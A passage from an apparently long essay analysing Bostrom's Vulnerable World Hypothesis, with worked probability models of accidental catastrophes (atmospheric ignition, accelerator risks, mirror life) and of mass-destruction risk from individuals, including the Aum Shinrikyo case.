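The simplest version of his argument concerns a system that needs all of its parts. If part *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ, the system fails with probability 1 − ∏(1 − *F*ᵢ). If each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that the system fails is a little under 10 per cent with ten parts and about 87 per cent with 200. An old family farm needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and the family could often borrow from the neighbours. A modern farm may need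 satellites, specialized chips and remote servers, and a failure in one of those can affect thousands of farms at once.

Real systems have backups, so Manheim needs further premises to conclude that frequent breakdowns would end civilization. People must be unable to go back to simpler methods, because they have scrapped the equipment and lost the skills. Failures must be rare enough that complexity keeps growing well past the point where anyone could safely reverse it. And failures must spread from system to system, or strike many systems at once because they share a supplier. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their metallic paint suppliers all bought pigment from a single factory, which had shut down.

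The hypothesis also assumes that weaknesses stay hard to find, and Manheim accepts that it would fail if they became easy to anticipate.

Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) support part of this in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, arguing that the world has become more vulnerable to large shocks as it has grown more interconnected, less diverse and more reliant on advanced technology. They borrow the image of a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. In the same way, the connections that make the world more vulnerable to large shocks also protect it against small ones. The ship that blocked the Suez Canal in 2021 cost billions of dollars in lost trade, which is tiny compared with halving world GDP for a decade. Examples like this and the paint factory show that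 failures spread, but they fall far short of showing that collapse is almost certain.

Manheim calls fragility a "fifth possibility", but also a "subclass or example" of Bostrom's vulnerable worlds. The second description seems closer, so fragility probably doesn't need its own type. Manheim argues that firms spend too little on backups because a firm can lose no more than its own existence, while its failure also hurts everyone who depends on it. This is a standard Type-2b problem, like the pollution he compares it to. But even a careful world planner would have missed some fragility and built the same systems. That part is Type-0, if "some technology" in the definition can mean a whole network of technologies.

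So the four types can cover the causes, but Manheim adds a remedy, which is to invest in resilience, the ability to keep going or recover after a failure. He thinks restricting technology and effective global governance would also help, while preventive policing and a narrower range of motives would not. He is surely right about policing, since there is no plotter to catch. He may be wrong about motives, since less selfish firms would presumably skimp less on backups.

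### Whole sets of technologies

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, questions whether technologies should be judged one at a time. Fire is dangerous, but much less so in a society that has fire-retardant materials, firefighting equipment, fire brigades and building laws. How destructive a technology is depends on what other technologies exist, so he would ask which collections of technologies people can reach, and whether they are likely to pass through one in which catastrophe is almost inevitable. Facts besides technology matter too. For example, whether a new virus causes a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can respond to it.

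This is a good objection to the urn metaphor, in which each ball has its colour before anyone draws it. It is a much weaker objection to the hypothesis itself, which Bostrom states in terms of "a set of capabilities". His definitions of Type-2a and Type-2b refer to "some level of technology", and only Type-0 and Type-1 mention "some technology". Changing that phrase would meet the objection without adding a fifth type, because Nielsen's point is about what to classify, not who causes the harm or why.

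The three questions apply to a whole scenario, which must include the defences that exist at the time as well as the weapon. A home-made virus that would kill a billion people in a world with slow vaccine production might kill far fewer in one that could make and distribute a vaccine within weeks. The same virus could therefore change from a Type-1 vulnerability to a gray ball as vaccine production and distribution improve.

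## Testing for Type-0: devastation that nobody foresees

A Type-0 vulnerability is hard to test for because people can't list dangers they haven't thought of. They can still notice when a technology does something new and ask how far to trust the argument that it is safe. Bostrom thinks the risk of accidental devastation is usually negligible. He would worry more about a technology that disturbs nature in a novel way or creates conditions without historical precedent, and the first nuclear explosion did both.

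### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was working on the American atomic bomb, thought that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything in the Earth's history and might start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air or the sea. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, took this seriously enough to notify his superior and order further calculations. Arthur Compton, another of the project's leaders, thought it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

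When nitrogen nuclei fuse in very hot air, much of the energy they release passes to electrons, which lose it as radiation. The reaction can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the electrons radiate it away, so the calculations compared these two rates. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately assumed values that exaggerated the danger. Even so, the calculated losses were greater than the gains at every temperature.

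Teller and two colleagues set this out in a 1946 report, LA-602. They were troubled that the margin of safety shrank at extremely high temperatures, although only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could produce those. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but added that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental foundation, which made "further work on the subject highly desirable". The Trinity test had already shown in 1945 that an ordinary fission bomb would not ignite the air, so the caveat mattered mainly for larger future bombs.

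### Castle Bravo and "Castle Bravissimo"

The United States tested one of those bigger bombs, an early hydrogen bomb with lithium in its fuel, on 1 March 1954. The scientists expected the test, Castle Bravo, to yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb yielded 15, about as much as a thousand Hiroshima bombs. They had assumed that only one isotope of lithium, lithium-6, would contribute to the explosion, but lithium-7 contributed even more. The blast destroyed much of the test equipment, and fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. One of the crew died.

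*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses Castle Bravo to illustrate one of three ways in which a scientific argument can fail. The bomb's designers had an adequate theory but a bad model, because they left out an important reaction. A calculation can also be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. Finally, the theory itself can be inadequate. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within.

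Castle Bravo was a serious experiment by experts who knew the stakes were high, yet its yield was nearly twice the top of their predicted range. Bostrom thinks it lucky that they were wrong about the yield and not about whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. He imagines a world, "Castle Bravissimo", in which life on Earth would have ended in 1945 because a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and this was as easy to overlook as lithium-7's contribution to Castle Bravo's yield.

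Bostrom argues that the risk of the first atomic bomb test igniting the atmosphere isn't quite a perfect example of Type-0. Suppose careful work had shown a 1 per cent chance of ignition, and settling the question would have taken another ten years. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted everyone to wait. But they would also have feared that Hitler might not, and they might have tested the bomb to keep Germany from having the only one. If the test had then destroyed the world, the accident would have resulted from rivalry, which would make it Type-2a.

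The scientists in this story put the risk at 1 per cent based on what they know, but the air in their world really can burn. The first test is therefore certain to kill everyone, which makes devastation "extremely likely" despite their low estimate. The story would be Type-0 only if they had wrongly calculated that the risk was zero and would have run the test even without a rival.

Germany may have been more cautious than the Americans feared. An account by Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, suggests that Werner Heisenberg had discussed a runaway reaction with Hitler, and that this may have further reduced Hitler's interest in the bomb. But nobody at Los Alamos could have relied on German caution.

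### Strangelets and the Moon

Bostrom gives particle accelerators as a cleaner example. Ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain strange quarks, and some theorists have suggested that it might be more stable than ordinary matter. If so, a small lump of it, called a strangelet, might turn the nuclei it touched into more strange matter until it had converted the whole planet.

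In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), and some people worried that it would make black holes. The public controversy began when the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them in a published letter. He wrote that the black hole scenario was not credible. He also mentioned strangelets, but called a disaster "not plausible". *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) recounts how questions about the collider's safety then spread through the media. Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists to investigate.

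*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists four conditions that would all have to hold for strange matter to cause a disaster at the collider: strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it would have to last for a while, collisions would have to be able to make these lumps, and the lumps would have to have a negative charge, because positive ones would pose no threat. Experts thought each of these unlikely.

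The panel also had evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have hit the Moon for billions of years. The panel estimated that iron nuclei have struck iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times with at least the energy reached at an older Brookhaven accelerator. If one of those collisions had left a dangerous strangelet on the Moon, the Moon would now be made of strange matter. RHIC would produce only about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

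The comparison isn't exact, because RHIC would collide gold at higher energies. Two beams that meet head-on can also leave slow debris, while debris from a cosmic ray keeps moving fast and might break up before it does any harm. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with one another in open space. Some of these collisions leave slow debris, which eventually ends up in new stars. A star that turned into strange matter would look something like a supernova, and supernovas are rare. From this, they calculated that the risk was less than two in a billion for each year RHIC ran. But their limit would not apply if a strangelet decayed before it reached a star yet lasted long enough on Earth to be dangerous.

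Jaffe and colleagues did not want to rely on such limits. They wrote that "no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". Dar and colleagues agreed that someone can always invent a special hypothesis that gets around the evidence, and they claimed only that RHIC was safe beyond reasonable doubt. This is a fair reply to someone who demands certainty, but it means that some of the confidence has to come from the theory of strange matter, which physicists do not fully understand.

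### Survival as evidence

Another accelerator scenario is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, and a violent enough collision might start a bubble of lower-energy space that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Jaffe and colleagues thought cosmic rays ruled this out, because about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had already happened close enough for their effects to have reached Earth.

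Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, noticed that this reasoning has a gap, because nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet. Even if such disasters happened every 10,000 years in a typical part of the universe, every observer would live in one of the few places that had escaped. People can check for disasters caused by strangelets and black holes by looking at other planets and stars, whose destruction wouldn't necessarily have killed anyone here. They can't check for vacuum decay this way, because the bubble would arrive at the same moment as the light from it.

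Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of the Earth's formation. If disasters strike a given place at random, on average once every τ years, that place has a chance of *e*^(−*t*/τ) of surviving for *t* years. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ were one billion years, only about one place in 9,000 would have survived that long. Nearly all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier, and the Earth's late formation would be a remarkable coincidence. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years. Jaffe and colleagues' work suggested that natural collisions would set off such disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators, so the annual risk from accelerators is below one in a trillion.

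This limit depends on a model of when habitable planets formed, and it covers only disasters that nature can also produce. Tegmark and Bostrom say that it does not cover disasters that only certain technologies make possible, such as engineered microbes.

Similar questions arose about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on Earth. A slow black hole made by the LHC might stay in the Earth, whereas a fast one made by a cosmic ray would pass through, so they also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones and still exist. They also wrote that measurements at RHIC implied that the LHC would be even less likely than RHIC to make strangelets.

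### When the safety argument may be wrong

Experts who calculate a tiny probability of disaster are really calculating the probability *if their argument is sound*. Ord and colleagues write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The probability that matters is then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, so P(X|A) is 10⁻⁹. Suppose also that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The first term is then just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Lowering the report's figure would barely change the total. The LHC reviewer Michelangelo Mangano once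 spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but even with a figure that small, the total in this example would still be one in a million.

A one-in-a-thousand chance that a scientific paper's argument is flawed is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also count around 30 steps in the argument by Dar and his co-authors. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about three in a thousand.

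The weak point in the example is the figure for the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. If that chance is one in a million, the total risk is only about two in a billion, and the correction hardly matters. Nobody knows the right figure. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument.

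A figure of 0.15 per cent doesn't seem so bold, because most flaws in safety arguments don't reveal a real danger. RHIC ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom spotted the survival bias in the case for its safety, and their corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny. Johnson (2016) notes in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's reasons for thinking that accelerators couldn't make black holes. But Ellis and colleagues had other grounds for thinking the LHC safe. Admittedly, this record has the same bias, since nobody would be left to count a fatal flaw.

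Ord and colleagues argue that the formula would not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil, for example, won't destroy the world. There is no plausible way for a pencil to do that, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two risks cancel. A collider that creates extreme conditions is different, because physicists have described specific ways it might go wrong.

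The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The case for the LHC's safety used two such arguments. Any black holes it made should evaporate at once, and if they don't, the survival of dense stars shows that they are harmless. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team assess the risk and another try to show that it is real. The LHC review did not do this, and four of its five authors worked at CERN, the laboratory that was building the machine.

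In cases like these, the laws of physics either permit the disaster or they don't, so a one-in-a-million chance of disaster means roughly a one-in-a-million chance that the experiment is a Type-0 vulnerability. With eight billion people alive, that risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which would justify much more checking.

### Why nature may not have tried it already

The argument from cosmic rays is strong because almost the same experiment has happened many times in nature. Anderson's objection to easy nukes, that they would already have happened in nature, is a much looser version of this argument. Nielsen considers the same objection to Ice-9, an imaginary form of ice that freezes all the water it touches.

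Nielsen thinks this argument is reasonable in some respects but doesn't account for the difference between chance and design. Water molecules have an enormous number of possible arrangements, and chance has produced only a minute fraction of them over billions of years. Someone who understood water deeply could concentrate on the arrangements most likely to be dangerous.

A chain of 100 units, with four possible units at each place, can take about 10⁶⁰ forms. If 10³⁰ new forms had appeared every second since the Earth began, fewer than one in ten trillion of the possible forms would have appeared. A particle collision has far fewer features that matter, mainly which particles collide, how hard, and how fast the debris moves. Nature's failure to destroy the Earth is therefore much better evidence that colliders are safe than that designed molecules or organisms are.

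Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin coat of oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants have little reason to suspect that fire is possible. But with a little oxygen and an intense spark, someone could light the magnesium, which burns so hot that it can take more oxygen from the carbon dioxide and spread the fire across the planet. If a well-meaning chemist started the fire by accident, this would be a very pure case of Type-0.

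### Mirror life

Many molecules of life, including DNA and the building blocks of proteins, could exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Living things mostly use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but in 2024 a group of scientists (38 of them, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned in the journal *Science* that mirror organisms could threaten life on Earth. One fear is that immune systems would not recognize such bacteria and antibiotics would not kill them.

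The warning has had an effect. In 2025 the synthetic biologist John Glass told *Nature* that almost everyone agreed creating mirror life was a terrible idea. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that by June 2026 some of the scientists who expect it to become possible were pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) estimated that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. The same month, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) described work on ways to detect it, and *In Deckung, Spiegelkeim!* (DocCheck, 2026) reported that the *Lancet* had included mirror bacteria among the major threats to humanity.

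Mirror life probably no longer counts as a hidden danger, because few informed biologists would now think the benefits of making a mirror bacterium outweigh the risks. If a laboratory made one anyway for money or prestige, the case would be closer to Type-2a. If someone made one to kill people, it might be Type-1.

Mirror life could easily have been a Type-0 vulnerability. Mirror molecules may help scientists find better medicines, and a mirror organism might have seemed an exciting next step. DocCheck points out that some of the people now warning about mirror organisms are the researchers who could create one. If none of them had asked what would happen when it escaped, a careful and cooperative world might have built it with good intentions.

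The argument that mirror life is dangerous could also be flawed, since nobody has a mirror bacterium to test. Under the formula, doubts about the argument should lower a very high estimate of the danger, just as they raise a very low one. But waiting does much less harm than going ahead and being wrong, provided that useful work on mirror molecules can continue. The science writer Tom Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than it might seem, and scientists still have to decide which research to allow.

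### If one laboratory holds back

The first laboratory's caution helps only if careless laboratories don't then go ahead with the same work, and Bostrom adds that a risk assessment is useless unless somebody acts on it.

Even careful actors can cause a disaster if there are enough of them. Suppose 20 laboratories independently consider an experiment that would be disastrous, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 64 per cent. If one laboratory permanently rules out the experiment, the chance falls only to 62 per cent. Although the laboratories all want the same thing, the one that most underestimates the danger decides for everyone. Bostrom calls this kind of problem the "unilateralist's curse".

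The first laboratory can do much more good by persuading the others, as the scientists who wrote in *Science* tried to do. Persuasion may be enough when the only obstacle is ignorance. When a laboratory stands to gain money or prestige while everyone else shares the risk, Bostrom doubts that appeals for voluntary restraint will work and thinks stronger global governance may be necessary.

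## Testing for Type-1: mass destruction within reach of individuals

Whether a technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how many people could use it, how many of them would want to, how often they would succeed, and how much damage each success would do. A technology can create this vulnerability by being extremely easy to use or by being extremely destructive, so no single factor is enough to classify it.

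### Ease against destructiveness

Bostrom compares three imaginary technologies. In "very easy nukes", anyone, however unskilled, can make a portable thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, which he says definitely counts as Type-1. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky device of a few kilotons. He thinks this might not count, because most cities would probably survive, although a rich terrorist organization would become much more dangerous. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a similar team also needs a year, but it produces a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release. Bostrom counts this as Type-1 because he thinks some group would probably destroy civilization within a few years.

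To see why the last two cases differ so much, suppose five teams try each year and each has a one-in-ten chance of success. If they are making bombs, they set off one every two years on average. If each bomb kills 100,000 people, they would need about 24,000 years to kill 1.2 billion, or 15 per cent of humanity. They might reach the economic part of Bostrom's threshold much sooner if people abandoned the cities. If the teams are making the biological agent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 per cent in the first year and 93 per cent within five.

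If each successful attack kills *D* people, reaching the threshold of 1.2 billion deaths takes about 1.2 billion ÷ *D* successful attacks. That is 1,200 attacks with a weapon that kills a million people each time, or one attack with a weapon that kills 1.2 billion.

A technology that requires 1,200 attacks to cross the threshold still seems less dangerous than one that requires a single attack, even if their estimated chances of crossing it are equal. Bostrom thinks that after one such attack the idea would be familiar everywhere and more people would act on it. But governments would also see the first few attacks and could react, whereas they would have no such warning if one attack were enough.

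### Counting the attackers

If *n* people are able to use a technology, and each has an independent chance *q* of trying to in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year has the same form as the chance that a secret leaks:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

Suppose *q* is one in a million. If only 10,000 specialists have the ability, the chance of an attempt is about 1 per cent a year. If 100 million people have it, and they are no more inclined to use it than the specialists, an attempt is practically certain, and about 100 people will try each year.

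Many attempts would fail. If each has a chance *s* of succeeding, the expected number of successes is *n* × *q* × *s*, which has to be compared with the number needed. The table keeps *q* at one in a million and varies the rest.

| People able to use it | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected successes a year | Successes needed | Chance of devastation in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
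| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1.2 billion | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1 per cent |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 | 1.2 billion | 1 | 1 | 63 per cent |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 | 1 million | 1 | 1,200 | Practically zero |
| 4 billion | 1 in 2 | 1 million | 2,000 | 1,200 | Practically certain |

The last row roughly corresponds to "very easy nukes". Even the top row's risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to about 10 per cent in a century and 63 per cent in a thousand years. Almost any constant risk becomes "extremely likely" given enough time, so anyone applying this test has to choose a period. A sensible choice is the time it would probably take to develop and distribute a defence.

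Nobody has measured *q*, so the figure of one in a million is an assumption. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter, which would mean more than 8,000 people worldwide. He reasons that human character varies so much that some fraction of people will choose any action, however reckless or self-defeating. He notes that hackers have already shut down city services to extort money, though he acknowledges that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon.

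This is a good argument that *q* is more than zero, but it doesn't help much in choosing between one in a million and one in a billion. For 100 million capable people, that is the difference between 100 attempts a year and one a decade. We can't settle the question from history either, because *q* is the chance that people would do this *if they could*, and hardly anyone has ever been able to.

Uncertainty about *q* should also make the estimated chance of devastation less extreme. Suppose *q* is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a billion, 100 million people have the ability, and a single attempt is always enough. The chance of devastation in a year is either about 100 per cent or about 10 per cent, which averages to 55 per cent. Averaging the two values of *q* before using the formula would wrongly give about 100 per cent.

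### Halving the apocalyptic residual

Bostrom thinks that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilization would more plausibly cut the risk by 5 or 10 per cent than by half, because nobody knows in advance whether a new technology would require one attacker or thousands. He suggests a roughly log-uniform prior, meaning that the number required is as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000.

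Suppose the apocalyptic residual has 1,000 members and the technology requires between 1 and 1,000 attackers. Halving the residual saves civilization only if the technology requires more than 500 attackers, because 500 would remain. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from 500 to 1,000 is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30 of an order of magnitude. That is 10 per cent of the range from 1 to 1,000, and would be 5 per cent of a range of six orders of magnitude.

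Bostrom also states the prior in terms of deaths. If a technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks the number that person could kill may be about equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion, or everyone. Killing 1.2 billion people would then take between one and 1,200 attackers. This range spans about three orders of magnitude, so the 10 per cent figure fits it best.

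These percentages assume that the residual is about as large as the top of the range. If the range runs from one to a million and the residual has 1,000 members, the initial risk is only 50 per cent. Halving the residual lowers the risk to 45 per cent, a relative reduction of one-tenth, even though the range covers six orders of magnitude.

The same reasoning applies to halving the number of people with access to the technology, or their chance of success, because only the product of the three numbers matters. A measure that made success a thousand times less likely would be far more valuable, since it would reduce the product by the same factor.

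### How long a civilization would last

The halving argument concerns whether devastation happens, but not when. Sotos (2017) modelled the timing in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. He supposed that *E* people or organizations can each end civilization, with the same yearly chance *P* of doing so. The chance of surviving *y* years is then (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*), and the median survival time is about 0.7 ÷ (*E* × *P*) years.

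In this model, halving *P* doubles the median survival time. So although Bostrom is probably right that a smaller residual would rarely prevent a disaster for good, it might delay one long enough to matter, if people used the time to build a defence.

To estimate how many people might soon have such power, Sotos looked up scientific papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. They had about 1.5 million authors, of whom almost 180,000 had written five or more. He thought that a few new discoveries could quickly raise *E* to 10,000, compared with about two today (the leaders of the United States and Russia). With *E* at 10,000 and *P* at one in ten million, the median survival time is 700 years, but the chance of disaster reaches 1 per cent within the first ten. If *P* is one in a million, the median is only 70 years. If the number of capable people also grows by 2 per cent a year, the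 700-year median falls to about 135 years.

Sotos also imagined a future in which hospitals employ a million people to engineer viruses that treat cancer and other diseases. If each of them could end civilization, *P* would have to be below one in a billion to keep the risk over ten years to 1 per cent. He doubted that human nature allows a value that low.

The model can show what follows from a guess about *E* and *P*, but it is not evidence that the guess is right. Writing papers that involve genetic methods is very different from being able to make a weapon, and Sotos agreed that far fewer people were engineering organisms. He also assumed that every attempt works. On the other hand, his *P* covers accidents and stupidity as well as malice, so it should be larger than *q*, which covers only people who want destruction.

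A good defence could bring *E* down to zero. Sotos replied that attackers might find a new method each time someone blocked an old one, that a remedy is useless until perhaps billions of doses have been made and distributed, and that governments would have to decide to use it in time. These replies suggest that defence is hard, but they don't show that it would keep failing for centuries.

In an earlier model, which Cooper published in 2013 and Sotos describes, the time to disaster depends heavily on how disaster is defined. Cooper gave each of ten billion people a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a biological agent that kills about half the population. He found that humanity would last 8,000 years on average before its numbers fell below 4,000. But at those odds, ten billion people would initially launch about a thousand attacks a year, and the first would come within hours.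 Civilization would pass Bostrom's threshold on the first day or so, and the survivors would presumably spend most of the 8,000 years as a small remnant.

### How well-meaning people could spread the ability

Even if none of the specialists who understand a dangerous technology would use it, one of them might still publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models this problem, which also arises when several laboratories judge whether an experiment is safe.

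In a model by Bostrom and colleagues, each member of a group estimates the value of an action, with a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, with a true value one standard deviation of the error below zero, each member has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that at least one member goes ahead is about half in a group of four and 97 per cent in a group of 20. Their example is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 and expected them to do little harm, when many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not.

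This matters for Type-1 because publication can increase *n* enormously. In the earlier example, 10,000 specialists together posed a 1 per cent yearly chance of an attack. If one in a thousand of them believes that publishing the method would help people prepare a defence, about ten will want to publish it. Once they do, 100 million people may be able to use it, and an attack becomes practically certain.

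The proposed remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. One way to follow it is to estimate the action's value on the assumption that everyone else's estimate is lower than one's own. In one version of the model, each of four members should go ahead only if the action looks at least one standard deviation better than neutral.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that even the inventors of the principle of conformity admit that history doesn't clearly support it. Conformity would also have stopped people who acted alone and were right. But the case for it seems much stronger when the action is publishing a method of mass killing, because publication can't be undone, while someone who wrongly withholds the method can still publish it later.

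### Aum Shinrikyo

The best evidence about what such people can do comes from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that ran the largest known biological weapons programme outside any government. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how it began as a yoga studio in the 1980s. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, at first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could help to avert. Later he taught that it was inevitable and only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. His teaching changed after the cult spent millions of dollars on the 1990 parliamentary elections and won hardly any votes.

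By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties, and offices in three other countries. Its leaders included a doctor and a man with postgraduate training in virology. It bought a military helicopter and land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium. Several members went to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's papers for the design of an earthquake machine.

The cult Aum Shinrikyo did kill people with sarin, a nerve agent. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) reports that the cult's attack on the Tokyo underground in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, and that its attack in the town of Matsumoto the year before killed seven. In an earlier attempt to kill the leader of a rival sect, the equipment malfunctioned and contaminated the attackers.

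The cult carried out several biological attacks between 1990 and 1993, apparently without harming anyone. Members who accidentally exposed themselves reported no ill effects. Bleek thinks the cult probably never had a dangerous organism. Even if it had, he expects that it would have failed at a later stage, such as producing the material or spreading it.

Much of this comes from a study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, who got their information from former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, thought that trained chemists could make chemical weapons by following a recipe, but biology was different. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said, as quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). (CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is the Washington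 think tank that published the study.)

The case suggests that *s* was very low in the 1990s, even for a group with money, staff, and years to work. Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. But Bleek blames the cult's bungling about as much as the difficulty of the task, and he points out that repeated failure did not make the cult stop. Danzig and his co-authors compared dealing with such groups to Russian roulette, where many chambers turn out to be harmless but some are loaded, and CNAS (2011) repeats the comparison.

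The case also shows that *q* is not zero, and that the people who would act need not be loners. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the crimes, and many of the others who helped probably didn't know what they were helping with. It is harder to say how common such groups are. Bleek knows of only one other case in which anyone outside a government tried to make a biological weapon and spread it through the air, the American anthrax letters of 2001. Cases may be rare because hardly anyone wants to carry out such an attack, or because most of those who want to do so expect to fail. The second explanation is more worrying, because those people might try if such attacks became easier.

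### Who would want to destroy the world

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, has argued that researchers pay too much attention to weapons and too little to the people who might use them. *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compares two imaginary worlds. World A has many kinds of weapons that could destroy it, and almost every citizen can get one. World B has a single weapon, which a quarter of the population can use. World A would still be safer if everyone in it were peaceful and a few people in World B wanted to die and take everyone with them. In the terms used above, a small *n* doesn't help if *q* is large enough.

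*The map of agents which may create x-risks* lists Torres's five kinds of agents that might cause a catastrophe by "error" or "terror": superintelligence, idiosyncratic actors, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists, and rogue states. Only the idiosyncratic actors and the two kinds of terrorist fit Type-1 well. Rogue states are powerful actors, and those with ordinary motives such as survival or conquest would belong under Type-2a.

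According to *Who shapes global risk*, two 2018 papers by Torres call for more concern about people who express "omnicidal" beliefs, meaning a wish to kill everyone, as dangerous technologies become easier to get. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, gives historical examples of each kind. These make it hard to believe that the residual is empty, but they don't show how many more such people there are, and nobody seems to have made a serious estimate. Many people also say that humanity deserves to die out but would never act to bring it about.

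Torres also considers a question from the researcher Luke Kemp about who would be most responsible for a global catastrophe. It might well be whoever developed and spread the technology, rather than the person who used it. Torres thinks researchers should study both groups. That seems right for Type-1, where someone intent on mass destruction can do little until many people with no such aim have made the method easy.

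In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. He named the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death, and the authorities send her to a labour brigade. Years later she receives a message from an alien civilization and invites it to invade Earth.

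Ćirković's basic point, which is surely true, is that circumstances can add people to the residual or remove them from it. He adds that totalitarian movements often glorify death, and that their victims may come to despise humanity. He also fears a vicious circle in which governments introduce surveillance to stop would-be destroyers, slide towards totalitarianism, and so create more would-be destroyers.

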